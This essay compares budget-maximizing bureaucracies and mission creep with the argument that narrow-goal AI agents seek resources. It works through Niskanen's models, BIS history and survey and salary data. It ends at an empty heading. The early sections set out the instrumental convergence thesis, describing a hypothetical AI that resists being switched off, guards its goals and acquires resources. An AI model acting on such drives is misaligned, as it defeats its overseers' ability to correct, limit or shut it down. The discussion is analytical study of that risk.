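# Budget-maximizing bureaucracies and mission creep compared with resource acquisition by narrow-goal AI agents

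## What does it mean to seek resources as a means to a goal?

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) opened in Basel in 1930 to collect and distribute the reparations that Germany owed after the First World War. The Lausanne Agreement had cancelled them by 1932, and in 1944 the Bretton Woods conference on the postwar monetary system called for the bank's abolition. According to the BIS's history, the bank now belongs to 63 central banks, has offices in Hong Kong and Mexico City, and houses the committee that sets capital standards for banks around the world.

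Many other agencies, charities and international bodies have also started with a narrow mission (the purpose for which someone founded them or pays for them) and, some decades later, had more money, people and authority than that mission seemed to need. Social scientists have been trying to explain this for about a century. Some writers on AI risk use a different argument to predict what looks like the same behaviour: almost any goal, even a trivial one, gives a capable agent a reason to gather resources. Organizations therefore look like a precedent, but whether they are one depends on why they grow.

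### Means, ends and convergence

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else. Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Instrumental convergence* illustrates the difference with airline passengers. They buy tickets because they want to be somewhere else, so they would turn down a ticket to the wrong city. A naive observer who saw that everyone on a plane had a ticket might wrongly conclude that passengers like buying tickets.

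Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would try to improve themselves and to act as rational economic agents. They would also protect themselves, guard their goals from modification and their measures of success from corruption, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

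His example was a chess-playing robot. In the transcript of a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he pointed out that a robot plays no more chess after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Space, time, matter and free energy help with chess, as with almost everything else, so the robot also has a reason to get more of them. Nothing in the goal of playing chess gives it a reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

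The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that achieving them would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals from changing), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. The idea is the same as Omohundro's, but Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for modern humans, but we would not normally say they have a drive to do it.

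The thesis is attractive because it allows predictions about an agent even when we know nothing about its final goals. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that if we trust the agent to choose sensible means, we can still say something about its instrumental goals. The argument applies to an AI agent (an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by acting through tools) whether or not the task is sinister.

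Bostrom's wording, however, leaves a gap between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, would find a billion dollars useful but is not at all likely to pursue it, because the time it would take is worth more. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to hoard resources first. Bostrom allows for some of this, noting that acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for agents that cannot do so easily or that face rivals of similar power. Arbital likewise treats convergence as a claim about the default case, with exceptions. Philosophers still dispute how much of the thesis survives such qualifications. One consequence that is useful for thinking about organizations is that an agent that wants money only as a means wants it only if the money helps and getting it costs less than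 it brings.

### What organizations accumulate, and how their purposes change

An organization can gain budget, staff or jurisdiction (the range of matters over which it has authority) without gaining the others. A legislature can give a regulator a new industry to oversee without funding more inspectors. A grant-making agency can pay out twice as much money with the same staff. An official may badly want more staff but regard new jurisdiction as a nuisance, so an explanation that works for one kind of growth can fail for another.

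Mission creep, a term people use loosely, is the gradual extension of an organization's activities beyond its original mission. The organization keeps that mission and adds new activities.

Goal displacement happens when people come to treat a means, such as a rule or the organization's survival, as an end. The sociologist Robert Merton (1957) explained how this happens in *Social Theory and Social Structure*. A bureaucracy needs reliable conduct, so it encourages devotion to its rules. Officials come to see the rules as absolute rather than as tools, and then cannot adapt to cases the rule-makers did not foresee. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen his citizenship papers because the law required five years of continuous residence and he had spent part of that time on Byrd's expedition in Antarctica.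 The dictionary entry *goals-displacement* credits Robert Michels with first describing the process, in his study of the German Social Democratic Party, and adds that the substitute goals often serve employees' interests.

Goal succession is the adoption of a new mission after the old one is achieved or becomes impossible. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity, reached that point in 1955, when the Salk vaccine proved effective against polio. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) recounts that the charity had to close or find a new agenda, and that it eventually settled on birth defects.

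These changes are easy to confuse because one organization can go through all of them. But an agency can displace its goals without growing, as in Balchen's case. Goal succession can be an open decision by a board, whereas mission creep may happen without anyone ever deciding on it. The classification also depends on how one describes the original mission. If the mission of the BIS was to handle reparations, its later work is goal succession. But its founders also gave it the task of promoting cooperation between central banks, and on that description it has been doing one of its original jobs all along.

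### Six possible causes, and the mark of each

An organization may seek growth simply as a means to its mission, which is the organizational counterpart of the argument about the chess robot. If so, it should seek growth where growth helps the mission, refuse it where growth hurts, and stop seeking it once the mission is done. Refusals are especially informative because most of the other causes also predict that the organization will often accept growth. The stopping condition needs some care. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck them, as long as this didn't interfere with anything it cared about. An agency that keeps its laboratories open after eradicating a disease might be checking in the same way, but this costs somebody money, so one has to ask whether the checking is worth it. Some missions,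 such as public safety, are never finished, and for them we can observe only whether the organization seeks growth that helps and refuses growth that hurts.

Personal gain is a less flattering explanation. A larger agency can bring its managers better pay, higher rank and more subordinates to share the work. In the best-known formal version, by the economist William Niskanen, the head of an agency seeks the largest budget that its sponsor (the body that grants the money, usually a legislature) will give. If personal gain is the cause, officials would seek growth that improved their pay, rank or ease even if it harmed the mission. They would pass up a useful expansion that brought them only trouble, and they would accept a smaller agency if it made their jobs more pleasant.

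An organization may also gain resources that nobody inside it asked for. Under sponsor push, the new money and tasks come from outside. When a crisis breaks, legislators want to act, and they give the work to whichever existing agency looks roughly suitable. Identifying sponsor push requires establishing who first proposed the expansion. Formal paperwork may not settle this, because an agency can draft a proposal and let a friendly legislator introduce it.

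Budget rules can lead an agency to expand even when its managers have little desire for growth. Suppose an agency forfeits any money it has not spent by the end of the year, and its next grant is based on this year's spending. A manager with no interest in running a larger agency would still have a reason to spend everything. A sign that the rules are responsible is that behaviour changes when they change, while the people, mission and sponsor stay the same.

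Goal displacement leads an organization to expand when members treat its survival as an end, because they then have to look for new work whenever the old work runs out. Such an organization outlives its mission or replaces it with another. This can resemble the pursuit of personal gain, but the psychology may be different. Merton thought that vested interests explained part of officials' resistance to change, and that pride of craft and attachment to a way of life perhaps explained more. Goal displacement also doesn't fit the picture of a single-minded agent. Bostrom's list includes goal-content integrity because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, and an organization that drifts from its mission has failed to protect its goal.

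Selection can make organizations look as if they tend to grow, even if none of them is trying to. Organizations that shrink tend to close or be absorbed in mergers, so histories and datasets mostly cover the ones that grew. If a thousand small organizations changed size at random and the smallest kept closing, a list of the survivors would still show a lot of growth. Researchers can test for this by listing every organization founded in some period and tracking them all, including those that close. If selection is the cause, the apparent tendency to grow should fade.

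### Why growth alone cannot identify the cause

A budget can rise from any of these causes, and several may operate at once. The history of the BIS fits more than one. Its committees can count as means to the mission, since cooperation between central banks was in the original remit. They can equally count as sponsor push, since the central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries created the Basel Committee in 1974, after bank failures in Germany and the United States. Sponsors had also given the bank work in 1950, when eighteen European countries created the European Payments Union, a system for settling trade balances, and appointed the bank as its agent. Someone who suspects goal displacement could point out that the bank continued after reparations ended.

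Even the lobbying that saved the BIS is hard to classify. By the BIS's own account, European central bankers successfully resisted the call for its abolition. But the governors of the leading central banks were both insiders and sponsors, since they sat on its board and ran the institutions it served. Selection is another possible explanation. The European Payments Union achieved its goal of restoring the convertibility of European currencies by the end of 1958, and its members dissolved it. A list of international financial bodies based on those operating today would include the BIS but miss the union.

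Studying a hundred agencies with rising budgets would teach us little more than studying one about whether agencies seek money as a means to a goal. It is more useful to study unusual cases, such as an agency that turns money down, or one whose budget rules change while its work stays the same.

### Whose goal is it?

Unlike the chess robot, which has a single aim, an organization has an official mission and members with aims of their own. Instrumental convergence can hold at either level. Applied to missions, the claim is that organizations with very different purposes, such as fighting fires or licensing drugs, all have reason to want more resources. Applied to members, it is that officials with very different private aims, such as promotion, interesting colleagues or a lighter workload, all have reason to want a larger agency. More money helps each of these officials, whether or not it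 helps the agency carry out its mission.

So the pursuit of personal gain can follow the same logic as instrumental convergence, applied to private aims. Bostrom's remarks about people fit this reading. He says that humans usually seek far more resources than they need to live, and he attributes much of this to the desire for status, friends and influence.

Members' aims can also work directly against those of the organization. Merton cites a report that officials who felt slighted by a newly elected superior would withhold information until he made mistakes, or send him more documents than he could sign, let alone read. Omohundro similarly remarked that when an agent made of many parts is irrational as a whole, the cause is often a conflict between parts that are each behaving rationally. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later treatment of the argument, adds that a system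 might create copies or proxies to promote its goals but would remain more certain of its own commitment to them than of anyone else's. This uncertainty applies to every member of an organization, since an organization consists entirely of proxies.

When an agency asks for more money, the money may be useful for its mission or only for the people who work there. Finding out which requires a case where the mission and the staff's interests conflict, such as a merger that would serve the public better but abolish the director's job.

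## Why would an agency head want the largest possible budget?

Niskanen argued that a larger budget makes almost anything an agency head might want easier to get. He built a model on this idea in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and expanded it into a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, in 1971. He assumed that officials pursue their own interests. Economists at the time usually assumed instead that officials acted selflessly to correct market failures, as Weimer (2013) recalls in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, an obituary by a former student.

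Niskanen (1996) wrote in *A Reassessment* that his theory began with the observation that some of his best friends were civil servants, and that they were intelligent, hard-working and devoted to their organizations. He didn't mean the theory as an insult to them. If officials are much like people in business, then agencies must behave differently from firms because their staff face different incentives and constraints.

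### An all-or-nothing offer

Niskanen called an agency a "bureau", which his 1971 book defined as any nonprofit organization that gets at least part of its money from a periodic appropriation or grant (quoted in Conybeare, 1984, *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*). The definition includes many charities as well as government departments.

The head of such an agency has one customer, the sponsor, which usually has no other supplier. The agency head offers a total output in return for a total budget, and the sponsor can accept or reject only the whole package. A shopkeeper's customers, by contrast, pay by the loaf and can stop buying when another loaf isn't worth the money.

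The head also knows far more than the sponsor about what the output costs. The economist David Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* how a head could exploit this by finding the largest output that costs just under what the sponsor thinks it is worth, then exaggerating the cost of every smaller output until they all look like bad buys. In the original model, the sponsor doesn't haggle or investigate. The political scientists Miller and Moe later studied other bargaining rules, which can change the result. The head's one firm limit is that the budget must at least cover the minimum cost of the promised output.

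Let Q be the amount of output. The sponsor values an additional unit at a − bQ, so a is roughly what the first unit is worth and b is how fast the value falls as output rises. Adding up the value of all the units gives the largest budget that the sponsor would grant:

B = aQ − (b/2)Q²

The minimum total cost of the same output is:

TC = cQ + dQ²

Here c is roughly the cost of the first unit, and d makes each further unit more expensive, so an additional unit adds c + 2dQ to the total cost.

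A head who wants the largest B will keep promising more output until either another unit is worth nothing to the sponsor or the total cost equals the budget. The first limit is where a − bQ = 0, or Q = a/b. For the second, setting B equal to TC and dividing by Q gives a − (b/2)Q = c + dQ, which rearranges to Q = 2(a − c)/(b + 2d). The head stops at whichever output is smaller. Niskanen called an agency "demand-constrained" if the first limit stops it and "budget-constrained" if the second does. When b is larger than 2d, the two limits are equal at a = 2bc/(b − 2d).

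### When cost stops the expansion

In Niskanen's example, a = 200, b = 1, c = 75 and d = 0.25. He compares the agency with a competitive industry facing the same demand and costs, which would produce 100 units at a price of 100 each, for a total of 10,000. The sponsor values those units at 15,000, so its net gain would be 5,000.

The agency head expands output further, to 2 × 125/1.5, or 166.7 units, where the minimum cost equals the entire budget of 19,444. Demand would allow 200 units, but the budget would not cover their cost. The last unit produced is worth 33.3 to the sponsor and adds 158.3 to the cost.

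The sponsor accepts this because it judges the package as a whole. The 66.7 units beyond the competitive output are worth 4,444 but cost 9,444, and this loss of 5,000 exactly cancels the gain on the first 100 units. The sponsor is left as well off as it would be with no agency, which in the model is just enough for it to agree.

This agency produces too much, but an efficiency expert would find no waste, since all the money goes into output and nobody could produce that output more cheaply. If unit costs didn't rise with output (d = 0), a budget-constrained agency would produce exactly twice as much as a competitive industry.

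Outside suppliers gain if a larger agency bids up the price of specialized staff and equipment. They then collect 3,472 more than the least they would have accepted, compared with 1,250 under competition. Niskanen expected these suppliers and the agency itself to become the main defenders of the agency's budget, because the people it serves get no net benefit from it "except by negligence".

### When the sponsor's appetite runs out first

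With these cost figures and b = 1, the changeover comes at a = 300. Suppose demand is well above that, at a = 400. The budget could cover the cost of up to 433 units, but the sponsor has no use for more than 400, so the agency head stops there. At that output, the budget is 80,000 and the minimum cost is 70,000.

Niskanen called the remaining 10,000 "fat", and others call it slack. The agency still produces too much, since the last unit costs 275 and is worth nothing, but it now also spends more than it needs to. An expert trying to work out the minimum cost should expect no help from the agency head, who gains nothing by finding it out or revealing it.

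The two kinds of agency therefore treat costs differently. In the example with a = 200, cutting c from 75 to 50 would let the head raise output from 166.7 to 200 and the budget from 19,444 to 20,000. Any further saving would leave the budget unchanged, because the agency would have reached the limit of demand. Niskanen concluded that new agencies, and those whose costs have risen for outside reasons, will watch their costs closely, while older ones and those facing a surge in demand won't care. He thought this explained why agencies try to reduce costs and also waste huge amounts, a puzzle that had intrigued the economist Gordon Tullock. An agency with many products, such as the US Department of Defense, could do both at once.

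An agency head can also try to make the sponsor want more. Raising the demand term *a* from 200 to 210 adds about 2,160 to the budget, and raising it from 400 to 410 adds 4,050. So Niskanen expected officials to spend a good deal of time on promotion, including claims of a public "need" or a military "requirement" that the sponsor must meet whatever the cost.

An agency head can also get a larger budget by having no rivals. A sponsor that can easily buy elsewhere will not pay much more than the going rate, so its demand curve in the model is nearly flat. With a = 112.5 and b = 0.125, a competitive industry would still produce 100 units for 10,000, but the agency could now reach only 120 units and a budget of 12,600. A head who cares only about money therefore has a reason to want exclusive jurisdiction too, and Niskanen complained that reformers were granting it by merging agencies with similar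 work.

Conybeare, following Miller and Moe, points out that the model explains how large spending will be but not why it rises over time. Once the head has obtained the largest available budget, the budget stays the same until demand, costs or bargaining power changes. To explain why an agency has grown for fifty years, one must also identify what kept changing.

### Do all of an official's aims call for a larger budget?

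The argument so far assumes that the head wants the largest total budget. Niskanen listed the things an official might care about: salary, perquisites, public reputation, power, patronage, ease of managing the agency and ease of making changes in it. He contended that all of them increase with the total budget. If so, we don't need to know which of them a particular official wants. He thought the assumption was adequate even for officials who care little about money and a lot about making changes in the public interest, and said that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their budgets.

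This is instrumental convergence applied to officials' private aims, not to the agency's mission. In the example, someone who wanted the sponsor to get good value would stop well short of 166.7 units.

The remark about distinguished public servants is weak evidence. Niskanen didn't compare them with undistinguished ones, whose budgets may also have grown. Some of the distinguished ones may have earned their reputations because they ran agencies when legislators badly wanted to spend money on the problems those agencies handled, in which case their budgets would have grown through sponsor push.

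A more serious difficulty is that budgets come with obligations. Friedman imagines two officials. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for himself, his secretary and the rent. Bernie has $1 million and doesn't have to do anything. I expect most people would choose Bernie's job, and Friedman evidently expects the same.

The head in Niskanen's first example is in Abe's position. The budget of 19,444 is the largest available, but the promised output uses up all of it. That leaves nothing for perquisites, and an agency that must do everything at the lowest possible cost is presumably not easy to manage. Weimer calls this the most common case, and in it the largest budget works against some of the aims that were supposed to make officials want it. It serves other aims on the list better. Abe may have plenty of patronage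 if he can choose who supplies the paper, and the newspapers may think him more important than Bernie.

Gallow's distinction between what is useful and what is worth pursuing also applies here, since a larger budget may bring slightly better pay and a lot more work. Niskanen later gave up part of his case on similar grounds. He cited research that found only a weak link between officials' salaries and their agencies' budgets, and he suspected that his years as a defence analyst had misled him. Military officers win promotion only within their own service, so they benefit when it grows. Officials who can move to another agency have less reason to care about the size of their current one. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy built a rival theory around senior officials who prefer attractive work to a large agency.

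The claim about public-spirited officials depends on what they care about. Someone devoted to the agency's own output, whom the economist Anthony Downs called a "zealot", might happily produce 166.7 units. Someone who cared about the public as a whole would stop much earlier, because the money has better uses elsewhere. Niskanen described himself as a zealot for efficiency during his time in government, and that kind of zealot would want to do the same work with a smaller budget.

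### From the total budget to the discretionary budget

Niskanen was uneasy about the model fairly early. Weimer, who attended a weekly seminar Niskanen led after deciding to leave Berkeley for Ford, remembers that Niskanen was troubled by the result that most agencies are technically efficient. The economist Earl Thompson had raised the same problem in a review of Niskanen's book. In the model, an agency starts to waste money only when the sponsor places no value on another unit of output. In *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, Niskanen (1975) agreed that this result didn't fit most people's impressions of bureaucracy, including his own, and accepted that he had never derived budget maximization from what officials want.

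The economists Migué and Bélanger corrected this problem in *Toward a General Theory of Managerial Discretion* (1974). They proposed that officials care about the discretionary budget, the part above the minimum cost of the output delivered. Friedman independently makes the same correction in his blog post. Niskanen at first responded coolly to Migué and Bélanger, but in 1975 he apologized for not having seen how important their contribution was.

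An agency's discretionary budget is the money left after costs. In a private firm this money would be profit, and a manager would typically receive a share of it. Civil service rules forbid an agency head to take any of it home, so the head has to enjoy it at work, through extra staff, a pleasant office, leisure or the comfort of not having to push anyone very hard. The head also has a reason to conceal the surplus, because a sponsor that discovered the true cost of the agency's work would offer less next year.

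In the notation used above, the discretionary budget is:

B − TC = (a − c)Q − (b/2 + d)Q²

The discretionary budget, which is what remains after the agency covers its minimum cost, is largest at Q = (a − c)/(b + 2d), half the output of a budget-constrained agency. With Niskanen's first set of numbers, output falls from 166.7 to 83.3. The budget is 13,194 and the minimum cost is 7,986, so the head has 5,208 to spend freely, or 39 percent of the budget.

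Niskanen called that output optimal for the sponsor in the sense that the last unit is worth the 116.7 it adds to the cost. The output is still below the competitive industry's 100 units. If costs rise because of input prices, a single large buyer that expands has to pay more for all its inputs, and an agency head protecting the discretionary budget takes that into account. Small competing firms don't, because each is too small to affect the price.

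Most officials probably care about both output and slack. In Niskanen's 1975 version, income and perquisites both depend on output, Q, and the discretionary budget, B − TC, and the head's satisfaction is proportional to Q^β(B − TC)^γ. The exponents β and γ measure how much the head benefits from each. The best output for the head is (β + γ)/(β + 2γ) times the 166.7 units of the original model. This multiplier is one half if β is zero, two thirds if the exponents are equal, and one if γ is zero.

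| What the head maximizes | Output | Budget | Minimum cost | Discretionary budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 166.7 | 19,444 | 19,444 | 0 |
| Output and slack, with equal exponents | 111.1 | 16,049 | 11,420 | 4,630 |
| Discretionary budget | 83.3 | 13,194 | 7,986 | 5,208 |

In 1975 Niskanen still kept the original model as one end of a range. By 1996 he wanted to drop the assumption that bureaucrats maximize their total budget and assume that they maximize the discretionary budget instead. He thought that zealots could be described as maximizing output, but that they usually lost to colleagues and politicians who wanted to spend the money differently.

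An agency head usually has to share the slack in the budget with politicians. In Niskanen's later account, legislators on the committee that oversees the agency threaten closer scrutiny, and the head placates them by spending some of the slack as they wish, for instance on jobs and contracts in their districts. The head then spends the rest with less interference.

Legislators also have little to gain by stopping the waste. An average US congressional district pays about 1/435 of federal taxes, so a representative who spends time making an agency efficient wins only that share of the savings for the voters at home. In a simple model, Niskanen calculated that this could make unit costs exceed their minimum by about 21 times as much as they would if the representative's district received all the savings. He doubted that actual losses were so high, since party leaders can reward oversight and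 do some of it themselves.

### Too much output or too much waste

The two assumptions about what officials want predict opposite faults. A head who maximizes the total budget delivers twice the output that would be best for the sponsor, at the lowest possible cost. A head who maximizes the discretionary budget delivers the right amount, or somewhat too little by the competitive standard, but charges far too much for it. Both budgets are well above the 10,000 that a competitive industry would receive, so an apparently excessive budget doesn't by itself show which kind of head is running the agency.

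A budget cut might help distinguish a head who maximized the total budget from one who maximized the discretionary budget. If the sponsor cuts the budget by 10 percent, the first head has no slack and must reduce output from 166.7 to about 154. The second still has 11,875, far more than the 7,986 its output costs, and could keep output where it was. But the second head might reduce output anyway, since cutting a visible service is a good way to get the money back.

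Under the 1968 assumption, every additional dollar becomes additional output, so the agency behaves much like one run by people who care only about its mission. Its budget is too large only because the sponsor and the public have other uses for the money. Under the revised assumption, the agency could lose more than a third of its budget and still do all its work. That surplus serves the goals of its staff and the politicians who share it.

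The revised assumption also changes how we should interpret an agency's refusal of new money or new work. Going from 83.3 to 166.7 units would add 6,250 to the agency's budget but 11,458 to its costs. A head who wanted slack would turn that down, and might well tell the sponsor that the agency should concentrate on its core mission. So a head who refuses to expand may be protecting the agency's mission, but may also be protecting the slack that makes the job comfortable.

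Changing officials' rewards would test more directly whether they seek larger budgets for private gain. Niskanen suggested in 1968 that the salaries of the top 5 percent of an agency's staff could fall as its budget for a given set of outputs rose. If senior officials seek larger budgets to raise their own pay, they should then start asking for less. But the scheme requires a good measure of output, because otherwise officials could raise their pay by quietly doing less.

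The revised theory is easier to believe than the original model, but its main weakness is that it is much harder to check against an agency's accounts. The total budget is public, whereas the discretionary budget depends on a minimum cost that outsiders don't know and the agency head has reason to hide. Niskanen admitted in 1996 that he couldn't formulate a testable hypothesis about how much of the waste was due to officials and how much to politicians.

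## Do officials want larger budgets, and do they gain from them?

Researchers, working mostly in the United States, have asked agency heads whether they want to expand and have checked whether people in growing agencies earn more than similar people elsewhere. The results fit the theory of the budget-maximizing bureaucrat rather badly.

### How much growth state agency heads want

The longest series of answers comes from a mail survey of agency heads in the fifty US states. Deil Wright, a political scientist, led it from 1964 to 1998. The La Follette School of Public Affairs' *American State Administrators Project (ASAP)* (2021) reports more than 11,500 responses from the waves up to 2008.

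In 1978 Wright's team surveyed about 3,300 agency heads, and almost 1,400 replied. The heads gave their views on expanding the services, programmes and spending of their own agency and of the state government as a whole. Wright and Hebert reported the results for a federal advisory commission and compared them with earlier waves of the survey.

| Share of agency heads wanting | 1964 | 1974 | 1978 |
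|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion of their own agency | 25% | 15% | 21% |
| Expansion of their own agency by 15% or more | 31% | nearly 50% | just under a third |
| No expansion of state government overall | 33% | 21% | 53% |

Most heads wanted their own agency to grow, but a sizeable minority wanted no growth. In 1964, half the heads wanted growth of less than 10 percent or none. People who want the largest obtainable budget should want more than that, particularly when state revenue is growing quickly, and it grew by an average of about 12 percent a year between 1963 and 1977. The 1974 answers fit Niskanen's theory better, but prices were rising fast that year, and some of the heads who wanted 15 percent more may only have wanted to keep up with inflation.

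Views on state government as a whole changed much more. Wright and Hebert connected the jump from 21 to 53 percent with Proposition 13, the tax-cutting measure that Californians passed in June 1978. Some of the jump may come from a change in the questionnaire, since earlier waves offered a range of percentages for this question and the 1978 wave did not.

In 1978, more than three quarters of the agency heads wanted their own agency to grow, while more than half opposed growth in the state government as a whole. Wright and Hebert compared them to a politician who favours budget cuts everywhere except in his home district. A kinder reading is that someone who chooses to run a health department probably thinks health matters more than most other things the state does, and knows what the department is leaving undone.

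Later survey waves show a similar spread. *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats* (Bowling, Cho and Wright, 2004) used eight surveys from 1964 to 1998 to place agency heads along a range from those who wanted no growth to those who wanted a lot. Answers varied widely within each year and shifted between years, and a "substantial proportion" of heads wanted no expansion of their own agency or of the state budget.

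Support for expansion varies by type of agency. In 1978 nearly 80 percent of the heads of "staff" agencies, which serve the rest of the government, thought the state should restrain its programmes and spending. Heads of criminal justice and human resources agencies were much keener on expansion.

Arapis and Bowling (2020), in *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, looked for other influences in about 9,500 responses from 1974 to 2008. Their logistic regression estimated how each factor changed the odds that an agency head wanted no growth. The heads' own characteristics and attitudes mattered, but so did governors, clientele groups (the people and businesses that an agency serves or regulates), state budgeting rules and the condition of public finances. Some of these influences lasted throughout the period and others faded. Whether agency heads want growth therefore seems to depend partly on circumstances,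 not only on the sort of person who takes the job.

Agency heads' motives are also related to how much growth they want, though not in the way Niskanen expected. Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, found that state agency heads who were concerned with the broad public interest, accountability and openness tended to want less growth. However, these studies rely on agency heads' descriptions of their own aims, and few people describe themselves as selfish.

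### Frugal federal executives

Senior federal officials' answers look even less like budget maximization. *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (Dolan 2002) used research from 1996 and 1997 to compare the public's spending preferences on 15 programmes with those of members of the Senior Executive Service, the top career managers in the US government. According to the magazine Government Executive, the executives wanted more spending than the public on only two programmes, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, 47 percent of the public wanted an increase, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the executives.

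This is a weak test of self-interest by itself, because most senior executives don't work on Social Security and so had nothing to gain from a larger budget for it.

Dolan also found that executives at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled. They thought extra money was better deserved by public schools, which the department didn't handle. Dolan argued that self-serving budget maximizers would have shown a larger gap between their support for spending on their own department's policies and on other departments' policies.

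This is better evidence, but a department contains many agencies. An executive who ran one research institute might have wanted more money for that institute and less for health care in general, and answers about broad categories of spending wouldn't show that preference.

### Should we believe the answers?

Officials may request larger or smaller budgets than they want. An agency head who privately wants no growth might still request 6 percent because they expect the governor to cut any request. Arapis and Bowling accept this, but argue that preferences deserve study because they are the goals officials start from when they plan a request.

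Sponsors see agencies' budget requests but not officials' preferences. *Wisconsin Agencies Request More Spending* (2024), an article from the American small-business lobby NFIB, gives a recent example. Wisconsin's governor told agencies to assume no growth in general state revenue for 2025–27, but their requests would have raised spending by nearly $6 billion, or 6.5 percent. About $4 billion of this came from the Department of Health Services. Some of the increase may have reflected ambition, and some the rising cost of services the state had already promised.

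Dolan herself noted that officials may also know things that the public doesn't. Most Americans tell pollsters that the government is wasteful, yet they ask for more spending when someone names a particular programme. Senior executives know more about how much the government already spends and what is politically possible. If the public knew as much, they might give similar answers, in which case the gap between the two groups has little to do with the executives' restraint.

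Officials may also give guarded answers because they know that demanding more money sounds bad. The state surveys are somewhat reassuring on this point. A guarded official would presumably hide the wish for a larger agency first, yet more than three quarters of the agency heads who responded in 1978 admitted to it. If some of the other respondents were hiding the same wish, the true share was higher. We don't know what the 58 percent who never returned the questionnaire wanted.

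Wright's question put services, programmes and spending together, so someone who wanted a larger discretionary budget had no way to say so. An agency head who answered "none" may only have been protecting existing slack.

The surveys are good evidence that not all officials want the largest budget they can get. They are much less useful for explaining why most agency heads want at least some growth. If the reason is higher pay, people in growing agencies should earn more.

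### Does growth raise pay?

The economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap studied federal white-collar staff in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (1989) and found no significant positive relationship between an agency's growth and its employees' salaries.

Johnson and Libecap used a sample of 15,000 people in 45 agencies who were on the General Schedule, the main federal white-collar pay scale, in 1980 and 1985, which they describe in *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (1994). Simply comparing average salaries would have been misleading, because an agency that hires a lot of lawyers will have a higher average even if nobody who already worked there earns more.

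Johnson and Libecap therefore used a regression to separate the effect of working in a particular agency from the effects of personal and occupational characteristics. They used the logarithm of each salary, so they could read each agency's figure as a percentage change in pay over the five years. They then checked whether pay had risen faster in agencies that had added more employees.

They ran many versions of this test and found a positive, statistically significant effect in only one. Even in that version, salaries at an agency that doubled in size would have risen only 4.4 percent relative to those at an agency that didn't grow. When they left out the Department of Defense, the effect was no longer significant.

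Niskanen was mainly interested in people at the top. When Johnson and Libecap (1994), in *The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy*, restricted the sample to senior administrative and professional staff, the effect was even smaller than for all white-collar staff, at 3.3 percent for a doubling in size. Salaries were about 1 percent higher in agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees than in those with over 100,000.

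Reclassifying jobs was an easier way to get a raise than expanding the agency. Supervisors often put jobs in higher grades than the work justified, which gave the typical employee about 3 percent more between 1980 and 1985 than Congress had authorized. A senior official would have had to roughly double the agency's size to gain as much through growth.

Five years is a short period, but Johnson and Libecap found a similar result for 1949 to 1990. They compared the pay increases that Congress authorized with the growth of the General Schedule workforce, allowing for inflation and unemployment. The workforce grew by 83 percent, but its rate of growth had no significant effect on the pay increases. Over the same period, state and local government employment grew by 292 percent and federal employment by 63 percent, yet average federal pay stayed between 22 and 39 percent higher than state and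 local pay.

### Why the link is so weak

Johnson and Libecap attribute these results to civil service rules. Most General Schedule employees are on a single national pay scale, which Congress usually raises by the same percentage for everyone, whatever has happened to their agency. Pay within a grade rises almost automatically with time served. Seniority also counts for so much in promotion that many qualified people move up even if their agency is shrinking.

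Growth creates new posts, but existing staff have to compete for them with outsiders, whom agencies can recruit at every level. The law limits top career officials' salaries to the pay of a low tier of political appointees. Congress also sets both the money for salaries and a maximum number of positions for each agency, which makes it hard for an agency head to hire fewer people and pay them more.

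Johnson and Libecap think politicians had reasons to prefer a weak link between agency growth and officials' pay. If officials could raise their own pay by enlarging their agencies, Congress would have to watch them more closely, and it was simpler to cut the link. Fixed pay also makes it harder for presidents and members of Congress to win over officials with promises of raises. If this is right, politicians created the weak link, so it isn't evidence of how officials would behave under an employer that rewarded them for growth.

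The closure of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated American airlines, fits this explanation. The board's staff fell from 734 in 1980 to 367 in 1984 without forced redundancies, and it closed on 1 January 1985. Most of the remaining staff moved to the Department of Transportation, often into offices that worked much as before. According to Johnson and Libecap, career officials put up no sustained resistance, partly because the closure didn't seriously threaten their salaries or promotions. Officials determined to maximize their budget should have fought harder, though this is only one case.

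If growth doesn't raise pay, public employees have less reason to vote for it. Johnson and Libecap cite a survey of Michigan voters by Courant, Gramlich and Rubinfeld, in which state employees, like the general electorate, wanted state spending to fall. But state and local employees wanted a small increase in local spending, while private-sector voters wanted a cut.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions about pay. Robert Young reviewed the studies of public-sector growth and salaries in "Budget Size and Bureaucratic Careers", a chapter of *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991). Johnson and Libecap cite the chapter as further evidence that officials gain few direct benefits from enlarging their staffs.

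### Promotion, later jobs and belief in the work

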